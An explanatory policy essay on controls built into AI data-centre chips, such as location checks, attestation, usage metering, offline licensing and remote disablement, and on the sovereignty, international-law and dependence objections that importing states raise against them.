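# Sovereignty and ownership objections to controls built into AI chips, and their effect on international cooperation

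## What controls in AI chips can report and what they can stop

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a computer chip, its firmware or its supporting software that report on the chip or limit its use for governance purposes. The chips at issue in AI policy are the data-centre processors that train and run large AI models, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia. Researchers and legislators, many of them in the United States, have proposed mechanisms that would show roughly where a chip is, sign a record of how much it has computed, or stop it when nobody renews its permission to run. Governments of importing countries object that a foreign power could use these mechanisms to watch or act inside their territory. Buyers object that they would no longer control hardware they have paid for. The strength of either objection depends largely on the mechanism, since requiring a foreign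 signature to keep a chip working takes far more control from its owner and host country than having the chip answer a timing signal.

Governments look to chips because chips are the part of AI they can find and count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, bases the case for governing AI through chips on three properties of computing power, or "compute". A large training run is hard to hide because it needs a building full of hardware and a great deal of electricity. A state can keep advanced chips from a buyer, which it cannot do with a published algorithm. And regulators can count compute in arithmetic operations and set legal thresholds, as the European Union's AI Act does by attaching extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

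Controls are easier to introduce because few companies make the hardware. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cite TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures chips, Nvidia, which designs them, and the Dutch firm ASML, one of the makers of production equipment. They also cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would leave almost all other electronics unaffected.

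### Why paper controls leak

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a year later it extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries that it suspected of passing chips on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, enforces these rules largely through documents. An exporter checks the buyer's name against the Entity List, the bureau's list of blacklisted organisations. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that this check is easy to evade because anyone can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars. Investigators may need years to expose the company and add it to the list. Once a chip has left the country, neither the exporter nor the bureau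 can reliably tell who holds it.

An end-use check, meaning a visit or inquiry to confirm that exported goods are where the licence requires, can only establish where the goods are on the day. In one case that CNAS describes, a smuggler set up a company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before the chips went to China. AI chips also suit smugglers because they are valuable for their size. *From Reaction to Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts Nvidia's 2023 shipments at over a million leading-edge chips worth about $40,000 each. It counts 609 chips to a freight box, which makes one box worth about $24 million.

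How many chips get through is much less clear. There is evidence of diversion, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, counters his claim with the open sale of H100s at a market in Shenzhen, fraud charges against three men in Singapore, and a Financial Times investigation that followed $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China over three months. CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips supplied between 1 and 40 per cent of China's capacity for training AI, with a median of 10 per cent. The width of that range mostly reflects how little is known about the size of the trade. This uncertainty is about as good a reason to want a better way of locating chips as the median estimate is. The range is also compatible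 with the view of the governance researcher Haydn Belfield, whom Ansari quotes, that most assessments find the diversion fairly small.

CNAS argues that because officials cannot tell a harmless holder of chips from a smuggler, they require licences for every shipment above a performance level, which burdens honest buyers. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if data centres in countries that are neither American allies nor adversaries could show that their chips had not been moved, the United States would have less reason to extend controls to those countries.

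### Location verification

In a location check, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number over an encrypted connection. The chip signs the number with its unique private key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to identify the chip and times the reply to limit how far away the chip can be. Using several landmarks can narrow down the area. The signed reply and its arrival time reveal nothing about the work the chip is doing, and the check sends no other data out of the data centre.

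Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the owner has declared the chip to be in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km in a millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 km of distance:

$$d_{\max} = \frac{200\ \text{km/ms} \times t}{2}$$

A reply after 3 ms puts the chip within 300 km. That circle includes Johor, Singapore and some nearby Indonesian islands. The nearest part of mainland China is more than 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 20 ms. The regulator therefore learns from this one measurement that the chip is not in mainland China, but not which of the three countries it is in, let alone which building.

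Extra delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Congestion, an indirect cable route and the time the chip spends computing its signature all lengthen the delay and so widen the circle in which the chip could be. An owner cannot shorten the travel time, and forwarding the message to a chip hidden in Shenzhen adds the time of the trip to Shenzhen.

That guarantee belongs to the strict bound, though, and the strict bound may be too loose to be useful. A chip in Johor on a poor internet route might take 25 ms to answer, which allows a distance of 2,500 km and no longer rules China out. Engineers therefore often calibrate: they measure how long replies usually take over known distances in a region and convert delay to distance at that slower rate. O’Gara and colleagues warn that an owner can beat a calibrated system by renting private fibre or a satellite link that is faster than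 the usual route, and the chip will then seem nearer than it is. (Radio through air also outruns light in glass. A regulator who wanted a bound that no link could beat would allow 150 km per millisecond, which stretches the 3 ms circle to 450 km and still leaves China far outside.)

Strictly, the exchange locates the chip's private key rather than the chip itself. If an owner can extract the key and load it onto another device in Johor, that device will answer correctly wherever the real chip is. Attackers might also corrupt a landmark's clock or flood it with traffic, and the usual remedy is to have many landmarks. Slow replies are easier for the regulator to handle. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that it could assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever it cannot rule that out. This shifts the burden onto honest operators with bad connections, and they list the rate of false alarms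 as an open question. Another open question concerns data centres that keep their machines off the internet for security, since an isolated chip cannot answer a remote server.

The scheme looks cheap. Ansari cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that a software version with several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. Transformer reports a higher estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. The top of that range is about half the value of one freight box of chips. The same article reports a successful demonstration on H100s with servers from Google's ordinary cloud service. It also notes that the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 to require location tracking, does not call for a kill switch.

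### Attestation and usage metering

The signature in a location check is a simple case of attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or the software it is running. According to Ansari, the manufacturer of the H100 fuses a secret key into the silicon at the factory. When the chip starts up, it accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. It can then sign a report of its identity and firmware, and anyone with the right public key can check that the report is genuine. Cloud companies have commercial reasons to want attestation. According to CNAS, Google uses a similar feature to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

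Commercial attestation protects the people who own or rent a machine from outsiders, but a regulator has to allow for the possibility that the owner is the attacker, with physical access to the chip and plenty of time. The think tank RAND, in a 2024 report by Kulp and colleagues that Ansari quotes, found that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack" (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip most AI systems run on).

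An attestation of a chip's identity and firmware also proves little about the work the chip does. To prove, for instance, that a developer ran a certain safety test or left a prohibited dataset out of training, the chip needs a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents even the owner cannot read or alter. In the H100 generation, this protection covered one GPU at a time, while the largest training runs use many thousands. Nvidia had said it would add broader support in a later generation.

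With usage metering, the chip counts clock cycles, arithmetic operations, data moved to memory or energy drawn, then signs the total and sends it to an authorized recipient. The content of the work stays private, although frequent readings would show when a company was training a large model. The H100 already has counters for most of these quantities, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for governance against an opponent because engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them.

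Even if every chip measured its own work accurately, someone would still have to confirm that all the chips in a cluster had reported and that several small jobs were not parts of one big one. In an example Ansari takes from a RAND model, a developer could in theory present the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95 per cent accuracy when operators cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

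### Offline licensing and remote disablement

Location checks, attestation and metering leave a chip running whatever the result, but offline licensing makes it stop or slow down unless it receives a fresh signed permission. The chip does not need a constant connection. O'Gara and colleagues divide the scheme into a licence, a meter and a throttle.

The licence is a small digital file that the issuer signs with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, so it can detect a forgery. Each licence names one device, so an owner cannot use it on a second chip, and carries a higher number than the last, so the owner cannot use it twice. The licence permits a fixed amount of work, which the meter counts down. At zero, the throttle slows the chip, in RAND's version to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel already sells a commercially similar product,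 Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock functions of a processor they have installed.

James Petrie, a researcher on compute security, has designed a system in which thousands of small blocks across the chip each check the licence and control an essential circuit, so that defeating one block achieves nothing. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Ansari thinks this transistor budget is tight. Smartcard makers have found that a circuit needs much more circuitry to resist attackers who monitor its power consumption or disturb its voltage at the right moment, and the published design leaves this out.

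Remote disablement, or a kill switch, is the ability of someone other than the operator to stop a chip from a distance. If the switch is a command sent over the network, the operator can defeat it by unplugging the cable. But disconnecting a chip that needs a licence only makes it stop sooner, because the chip is off by default and runs only while its licence lasts. Whoever issues the licences therefore has a slow kill switch, which they use by not renewing. The delay depends on the size of the licence: if it permits 30 days of use at full speed, the operator has 30 days after the last renewal, or 60 at half speed. The issuer can also tell how hard each chip is working from the frequency of renewal requests.

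Licensing also raises the consequences of refusing the milder mechanisms. Without it, an operator can block a location check by dropping the messages and face, at worst, suspicion or a legal penalty. CNAS (2024) proposed operating licences for cases where a user refuses a legally required verification or is found to have acquired the chip in breach of export controls. If licence renewal depends on a good location reading, the location check becomes mandatory in practice.

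The table compares the mechanisms. The ratings in the last column use Ansari's scale, where "near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, "requires R&D" means it is plausible but lacks a working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has a clear path to building it.

| Mechanism | What leaves the site | Who receives it | Who can act on it | Can the operator refuse? | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
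|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A signed reply and its timing | Landmark servers of a regulator, manufacturer or contractor | The regulator, through inquiries, penalties or refusal of further exports | Yes, by blocking the messages; the regulator may assume the worst | Near-term in software; requires R&D for strong tamper resistance |
| Attestation | A signed statement of identity and firmware | A cloud customer, manufacturer or regulator | The recipient, by withdrawing trust or business | Yes, at the price of that trust | Near-term with existing commercial features; requires R&D against states with physical access |
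| Usage metering | Signed totals of work done | A regulator or treaty body | The recipient, through inquiries or penalties | Yes, unless a licence depends on reporting | Requires R&D |
| Offline licensing | A renewal request with the device's identity, perhaps with meter readings | The licence issuer | The issuer, by not renewing | Only by accepting a stop or slowdown | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Nothing, if it works by command; a renewal request, if it works by licence | The holder of the key | The holder of the key, at once or at the next renewal | A command, by disconnecting; a missing licence, only by tampering | Requires R&D; speculative politically |

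These ratings are one author's reading of published work, and Ansari took the lower rating where sources disagreed. Secret work by chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further along. The H100 demonstration fits the rating for location checks. Research on licensing had advanced little since August 2024, when specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy held the workshop that led to the report by O'Gara and colleagues. That report called research on hardware licensing for AI "nascent" and left basic questions open, including how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips and which quantities to meter. It also favoured mechanisms that owners could add to existing chips, because new designs take years and the stock of chips without any mechanism grows in the meantime.

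### Enforcing one state's law and verifying a shared agreement

The same signed reply can serve two very different political arrangements, and much of the argument over sovereignty depends on which one people have in mind.

In unilateral enforcement, one state applies its own export law. In the American case, the US government writes the rule, an American company builds in the mechanism, and that company or an American agency reads the result. An operator in Malaysia or the Gulf becomes subject to the scheme by buying the chip, and its own government may have had no say. The rule can also change. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, records that on 13 January 2026 BIS formalised a decision to permit exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. That change loosened the controls, but a later one could tighten them, and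 a licence scheme tied to American law would apply either change to data centres abroad.

A verification agreement between states lets each check that the others are complying. Each state accepts the limits it wants to see on the others, and each needs evidence it can trust without trusting its rival. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites with the consent of the states concerned but, as Ansari points out, cannot shut down reactors remotely.

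How strong a mechanism must be also depends on whom it is used against. A smuggler who already has the chips in Shenzhen may not care whether anyone discovers that he has broken the seal, so a mechanism meant to stop him has to withstand tampering. A state that cheats on an agreement it has signed usually wants to avoid detection. Ansari argues that against such a state, it is enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find, and that breaking open thousands of chips one at a time is implausible even for a government. Agreements could therefore rely on hardware that is not completely tamper-proof, unless a party decides to violate them openly.

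A treaty limiting AI training would require more of these mechanisms, in some ways, than an export ban does. Enforcing an export ban mainly requires knowing that a chip is not in a forbidden country, which is what existing hardware comes closest to showing. Enforcing the treaty would require establishing how much computing each party had done and for what. Ansari puts metering, cryptographic proofs of training and built-in off-switches at the core of treaty verification, but these are among the least mature items in the survey. Physical inspection is the exception, because states could carry it out now. Remote disablement scores well for dealings between two states if they share the authority to use it, but no one has designed in detail how they would share it.

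Controls built into chips may not be widespread before the countries that could require them lose the leverage to do so. Ansari relies on an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that the controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop fully and another 4 years to spread widely enough. Work that began in April 2026 would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari roughly projects that the few countries that now dominate chipmaking could lose their leverage as early as 2032 or keep it until about 2036.

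## Acting on another state's territory without its consent

American officials would need Malaysia's permission to enter a data centre in Johor and check its chips against a list. The sovereignty objection to hardware-enabled mechanisms is that the US government also needs permission to have the chips report to it, and especially to switch them off. Whether the objection holds depends on an old distinction in international law between making rules and enforcing them.

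### Making rules and enforcing them

Sovereignty here means a state's exclusive right to exercise public power in its own territory. *Violations of Territorial Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, a book chapter on cyber operations by states, describes sovereignty as including the rights to control who enters and to forbid other states from asserting jurisdiction or performing official acts there without consent. A foreign company acting privately, however, can collect data from its customers in Malaysia without infringing Malaysian sovereignty, though it may well break Malaysian law.

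Enforcement jurisdiction is a state's power to carry out its laws through acts such as arrest, search and seizure. States are much freer to make laws about events abroad than to enforce them there, and lawyers usually trace this difference to a collision at sea in 1926. The French steamer Lotus ran into a Turkish ship, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas, and eight people from the Turkish ship died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested and prosecuted one of her officers, Lieutenant Demons. France protested that Turkey could not try a foreigner for acts outside Turkey unless it could point to a rule of international law that allowed the trial.

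The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled for Turkey in 1927. It held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. But it found no general ban on a state applying its laws to people, property and acts abroad, as long as it exercises that jurisdiction within its own territory. Because Turkey had arrested and tried Demons on its own territory, France had to show that a rule prohibited the trial, and it could not.

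In *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore*, the American judge recorded that the court split six to six and that the president decided the case with his casting vote. Many lawyers now think states have less freedom to regulate conduct abroad than the court allowed, and expect a state to show some real link to whatever it regulates. The ban on enforcing law abroad remains much more widely accepted.

Under this distinction, the United States can make it an offence in American law for a Malaysian company to pass an H100 to a Chinese one, and can prosecute the Malaysian company's director if he enters the United States. But it cannot lawfully send marshals into Malaysia to seize the chip without Malaysia's consent.

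### The argument in full

1. A state may not enforce its law in another state's territory without that state's consent.
2. A chip that reports to a foreign authority, or obeys one, enforces that authority's law in the place where the chip is.
3. The host state has not consented.

Therefore the foreign state acts wrongfully.

Whether an act is wrongful affects how the host state may respond. A state that suffers a wrongful act may take countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful, if they are proportionate to the injury and meant to make the other state comply. If the act is merely unwelcome, the host is limited to responses that are already lawful, such as banning the chips.

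### Whether sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace

The ban on enforcing law abroad clearly applies when a state sends marshals into another country, but it is harder to apply when the state sends only a signal. Governments disagree about whether sovereignty by itself forbids anything in that case.

France takes one of the strictest views. Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of France (2019)* (2019) reproduces a statement by the French defence ministry that a cyberattack on French digital systems, or any effect produced on French territory by digital means, breaches French sovereignty if a state is behind it. According to Opinio Juris' *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019), the ministry counts any operation that breaches the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system as a cyberattack. France judges the seriousness of a breach case by case. Seriousness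 affects how France may respond, but even a minor breach violates its sovereignty.

Britain disagrees. In a 2018 speech quoted by Just Security, the Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, said that international law had no specific rule against violating territorial sovereignty by interfering with computer networks. The UK government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) repeats the point in more careful language, and Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of the United Kingdom (2022)* (2022) shows ministers restating it a year later. For actions that fall short of force, Britain relies on the rule of non-intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Its examples are hostile operations that manipulate an election, undermine the stability of a financial system or target essential medical services.

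These two tests lead to different conclusions about chips. An unauthorised location reading could count as a breach of confidentiality in France, but Britain would consider it lawful because it coerces nobody. A shutdown has an effect on French territory by digital means whatever its purpose, whereas Britain would consider both its purpose and its consequences. Disabling forty smuggled processors in a private warehouse is probably not coercion of the host state, but disabling a country's main AI cluster until it changed its foreign policy almost certainly is.

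More states share France's position than Britain's. An analysis published by the European Society of International Law finds that most states with a stated position apply the principle of sovereignty to cyberspace, and it calls Britain the "arch sceptic". *Mapping the Position*, a survey of these statements, counted 27 states that had set out a view on sovereignty individually and 55 members of the African Union that had done so jointly. JURIST's *EU Council approves declaration on international law in cyberspace* (2024) reports that the EU's member governments approved a declaration in November 2024 that treats cyber activities as prohibited if they violate another state's sovereignty. Thailand, a possible buyer of American chips, said in July 2025 that sovereignty applies in full, according to Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025).

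A government can want an open internet and still object to foreign officials operating inside its computers, as France does. The objection therefore does not follow the division that *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) draws between Russia and China, which want strict national control of networks, and Western states that favour an open internet.

Although a majority accepts the principle, what breaches it is still disputed. Most of the experts who wrote the Tallinn Manual, an influential unofficial restatement of the law on cyber operations, looked for harmful effects and did not think that planting malicious code in a foreign system was enough. *Violations of Territorial Sovereignty in Cyberspace* criticises this view on the ground that states have traditionally had the right to keep foreign officials out, whether or not they do any damage. On that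 reading, a foreign authority's reporting function could infringe sovereignty even though it harms no one, while under the Tallinn majority's view a location check almost certainly does not.

State practice favours the more relaxed reading. In 2019 French gendarmes took over the server that controlled Retadup, a network of infected computers, and used it to remove the malicious software from machines around the world. In 2020 French police harvested messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network with users in many countries. An article in Lawfare points out that France's own rule would make both operations violations of other states' sovereignty, along with the international takedown of Emotet, another network of infected computers. It concludes that states need a threshold below which an intrusion does not count as a violation. The two French operations resemble what a chip mechanism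 might do, since one changed what devices abroad did and the other took data from them. France would therefore find it awkward to call a timing signal unlawful.

### Whose act it is

Sovereignty restrains states, but a chip may report first to Nvidia, a private company. France and Britain agree that a state is responsible for what private persons do on its instructions or under its direction or control. France's statement also covers bodies that exercise governmental authority.

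Suppose Nvidia collects location data from chips in Malaysia to provide technical support, and BIS later demands the records from Nvidia's offices in California. BIS would then be exercising public power over an American company in America, which the Lotus judgment clearly allows. To claim that the United States had acted on its territory, Malaysia would have to argue that Nvidia had been collecting the data for the US government from the start.

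The argument is easier to make if an American statute requires Nvidia to build in the check and report the results, because the company would then have no commercial reason to do so. Even then, a general legal duty is not obviously an "instruction" as lawyers use the term. Companies everywhere keep records on foreign customers because their home states require it, and governments do not usually treat the clerks who file them as agents of a foreign power. An order to disable particular chips by serial number is much more clearly an instruction.

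The claim that a chip "enforces" foreign law is too broad, because a mechanism may only report information, and a company may operate it without acting for a state. The claim is strongest when a government chooses the target and the mechanism stops a machine from working.

### Whose consent counts

When a company in Johor accepts Nvidia's terms of sale, it may agree to let its chips report their location. But it cannot consent on Malaysia's behalf to a foreign government exercising power on Malaysian territory, because only the state can give that consent.

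If the owner of a system knows about a report and has agreed to it, the report is hard to call a breach of confidentiality, even under France's wide definition. A disclosed mechanism is therefore easier to defend than a hidden one, although neither has the host government's permission.

A government can consent to another state's actions on its territory, as Singapore has done for some checks, and treaty inspections depend on the same kind of agreement. More often a government has said nothing. Lawyers do not normally infer consent from silence alone, but if a government knowingly lets in chips that send reports for years without complaining, it weakens any later claim that each report was an intrusion.

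### How far American export law already reaches

American rules already apply to AI chips in the countries where chip mechanisms would operate. These rules cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a single foreign country. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 advanced AI chips needed a licence if they were going to any of about 40 countries, or to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another restricted country. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur could therefore need American permission to sell a server with these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in the same city.

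BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the licence requirement applies to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or "Country Group D:5", wherever the company itself is located. D:5 is the list of countries under an American arms embargo (Crowell & Moring, 2026) and includes China. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) gives Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia as examples of places where the requirement applies. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), published in June, added that the guidance covers products containing the chips as well as the chips themselves.

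BIS had introduced the requirement in November 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved part of it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. That May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme's new requirements, and some exporters mistakenly took this to mean that the 2023 requirement had lapsed too.

BIS asserts authority even over some chips that no American company designed. In May 2025 it warned that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D processors were probably subject to American export law wherever anyone used them, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under a November 2026 rule, a data centre abroad may also need a licence for chips it has already installed if it starts renting enough of their capacity to Chinese companies, National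 Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports.

A host government may find these rules overbearing and may doubt that a chip's American origin is a good enough link to justify them, but BIS enforces them within the United States. It can fine an exporter, refuse a licence or put a foreign company on the Entity List, which cuts the company off from American suppliers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* notes that BIS can list even companies that have broken no export rule. These measures can harm the company in Johor without the United States exercising any power there.

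Under the May guidance, genuine data-centre operators who otherwise comply with the rules need not stop using chips they already have "until further notice" from BIS. If BIS gave that notice today, an operator in Malaysia would have to decide whether to obey, and its own government could tell it not to. If a hardware mechanism prevented the chips from running without a current American licence, BIS could enforce the notice by declining to renew the licence.

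### One data centre, three ways of enforcing the rule

Suppose a Malaysian company in Johor owns 1,000 H100s. An American rule requires the chips to stay in Malaysia, but Malaysia has told the United States that it does not agree to any checks on its territory.

In the mildest version, BIS makes monthly reports a condition of sale, and an employee of the company emails a list of serial numbers and addresses. The United States has made a rule about conduct in Malaysia, and the company has chosen to follow it. If the company stops reporting, BIS can respond only from within the United States, by refusing the next licence. Malaysia might object that a compulsory demand addressed to someone on its territory is already a kind of enforcement, but this objection is weak because Malaysia can simply forbid the company to answer.

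Suppose instead that the chips answer a landmark server automatically, and the results go to Nvidia and then to BIS. BIS would get much the same information, and a signed reply would reveal less about the company than its monthly email did. But no employee would decide each month whether to cooperate, and the Malaysian government could stop the reports only if it knew the function existed and required the company to block it. Britain would see no violation. On the French view, it would depend on whether the owner had agreed and whether Nvidia was acting for the American government. Whether this version violates Malaysia's sovereignty is therefore open to serious argument.

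Finally, BIS decides that the company is helping a Chinese customer and orders Nvidia to shut the chips down. The objection becomes strong here, because this is very close to sending officials to Johor to unplug the chips. A government has chosen the target, a private company has acted on its instructions, and equipment in Malaysia has stopped working against the wishes of the Malaysian state. This meets the French test and probably also a test based on harmful effects. Britain might still ask whether anyone had coerced Malaysia itself or only a company there.

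An American lawyer would have a better reply if the chips ran on expiring licences. BIS would then send no command to Malaysia. It would only decline to renew a licence, much as it might decline to approve the next shipment, and states are free to stop supplying each other. But a refused shipment leaves the company with the machines it has, while a lapsed licence stops machines already in Malaysia because they were designed to need American approval. The host government seems to have the stronger argument, though it rests on analogy and is weaker if the company bought the chips knowing that the licence could lapse.

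A location check can also trigger a shutdown. Ansari describes a proposal by Brass and Aarne for "region locking", in which a chip disables itself if nobody can verify where it is. Because the same mechanism then both reports the location and imposes the penalty, arguments that excuse passive location readings no longer apply. Ansari also notes that Petrie and colleagues thought fully automatic compliance checks on the chip were unlikely to be feasible, partly because governments would see them as a violation of sovereignty.

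### Laws that may forbid the data flow

A government can pass a law to stop a chip from reporting without first establishing that the reporting violates international law. China and the European Union both have laws that might apply, but these laws cover less than they first appear to.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored on the mainland to foreign "justice or law enforcement institutions" without official approval (DigiChina's English translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). Practitioners treat it as a blocking statute, a law that stops people from complying with foreign demands, and Chen (2025) lists it as one in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. The law defines data as any record of information, so a list of chip locations counts as data. Breaches can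 bring a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million yuan and the loss of a business licence if the consequences are serious.

The article would clearly cover a Chinese cloud company that emailed BIS a list of its H200s, assuming that BIS counts as a law enforcement institution, which it probably does. An automatic location check fits the article less well. The recipient may be Nvidia, which is not a law enforcement institution. The chip creates its reply during the check by signing a random number, so the reply was not "stored" beforehand, and the landmark server calculates the chip's location from outside China. Chinese authorities could still treat the arrangement as an evasion and apply the article based on its purpose, but the text does not clearly cover it.

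They also have another route. Article 31 provides for controls on sending "important data" abroad, whoever receives it, and Article 21 has regulators draw up catalogues of what is important. If a catalogue included the location or workload of large AI clusters, a report to Nvidia would come under those controls. (The law does not keep to China's own territory, either. Under Article 2, China can pursue people abroad whose handling of data harms its national security, which is the same freedom to make rules about foreign conduct that the United States relies on.)

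Article 36 lets Chinese authorities handle foreign requests under a treaty or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. An operator who answers an American demand without approval breaks Chinese law, but an agreement with Beijing could make the same report lawful.

Article 32 of the EU's Data Act binds only "providers of data processing services", which in practice means cloud companies, including neoclouds, the firms that specialise in renting out AI chips. It does not cover a company that runs its own chips for its own purposes, or Nvidia when it merely sells hardware. Providers must take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the Union, but only where handing it over would conflict with EU or national law. Anyone invoking the article against location reports from chips would therefore have to identify another law that the reports broke.

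Where there is such a conflict and no international agreement covers the foreign authority's order, a provider may comply only if the foreign system requires such orders to be reasoned, proportionate and specific, and lets a court review the provider's objection and weigh its interests under EU law. An order can be specific, for example, by having a sufficient link to certain suspects or infringements. An American request about one cluster suspected of smuggling might meet these conditions, but a standing order to report every chip in Europe would have trouble doing so. It is also uncertain how far the article protects data about the provider's own machines, since the provider's duty to notify customers concerns requests for the customers' data.

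Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reports that a package of amendments that could change the Data Act was still under negotiation in June 2026, and that European industry groups did not expect the Parliament to settle its position before early 2027.

Both laws deal with information leaving a territory. They therefore apply best to the emailed list, where the sovereignty objection is weakest, and barely apply to a shutdown command coming in. A host country would need a different law for that, such as an offence of interfering with computers. The Lotus judgment would help the host country because the court accepted that a state may treat an offence as committed on its territory if the effects occur there, even when the offender was somewhere else. Malaysia could therefore charge an engineer in California who had shut down machines in Johor, subject to any immunity he could claim for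 acting on a government's orders. It would have to wait until he came within reach to arrest him, as Turkey did with Demons.

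## Dependence on hardware that a foreign power could switch off

If Malaysia signed an agreement that let the US government stop American AI chips on Malaysian soil, most of the legal objection would disappear, because Malaysia would have consented. But Malaysia might still fear coercion. Ten years later, its hospitals and tax office might run on those chips, and the US government might threaten to stop them to win Malaysia's support in a trade dispute. A government could also object to a licence for the chips because the United States would be within its rights to let it lapse, which would leave the government with no legal remedy.

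### What governments mean by AI sovereignty

Governments usually discuss this fear as a matter of "AI sovereignty", a looser idea than sovereignty in international law. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) define it as a range of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make its own decisions about critical AI infrastructure, and they state that it does not mean doing without foreign suppliers. They say governments' interest comes from four aims: keeping critical systems secure and running, capturing economic value while limiting dependence, having AI that fits local languages and laws, and gaining influence over international rules.

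A kill switch matters much more to some of these aims than to others. In *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, Chavez (2024) found that government projects to build language models most often cited protecting national languages as their sovereignty goal. A foreign-controlled chip can serve that goal while it is running. But he also found fears of being cut off. Japan's Fugaku project listed independence from foreign technology as a goal in its documents, and Australia's national science agency warned that foreign models might become inaccessible or change abruptly.

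By 2026 that fear had led to a diplomatic demand. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, describes a visit to Washington by Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Viola's main request was a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and models. He did not get one, but the EU still joined the alliance.

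"AI sovereignty" can mean autonomy, resilience or self-sufficiency. Autonomy is the ability to make decisions without a foreign government's permission. Resilience is the ability to keep services running when a supplier fails or turns hostile. Self-sufficiency means making everything at home. A country that imports chips from two rival suppliers and keeps a warehouse of spares may be fairly resilient without being self-sufficient. Self-sufficiency does not guarantee resilience either, because a country's only chip factory may sit on an earthquake fault.

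Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country could be self-sufficient in every layer of AI, from minerals to applications. They rate the EU's member states as leaders in every layer except computing hardware. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) defines "strong" sovereignty as complete domestic control and "weak" sovereignty as leaving some control with trusted allies. Many countries had accepted the weak kind by relying on Nvidia's chips. A government can object to a kill switch without wanting strong sovereignty, because it may be content to import every chip it uses but still refuse any that a foreign government could switch off.

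### From dependence to coercion

The argument runs as follows:

1. Essential services in the importing country come to rely on the chips.
2. A foreign government can stop the chips, or threaten to.
3. The importing government will therefore avoid policies that might provoke it, even if nobody makes the threat aloud.

Therefore the control is unacceptable even if nobody ever uses it.

Reliance on AI chips for essential services is still partly a forecast. Tanner and colleagues say AI could manage power grids and emergency response. Much of the work large clusters do today is training models, and a month's interruption to training delays research but doesn't disrupt emergency services. But countries buy data centres to use for years, so a government has to consider what it will be running on the chips by the end of that period.

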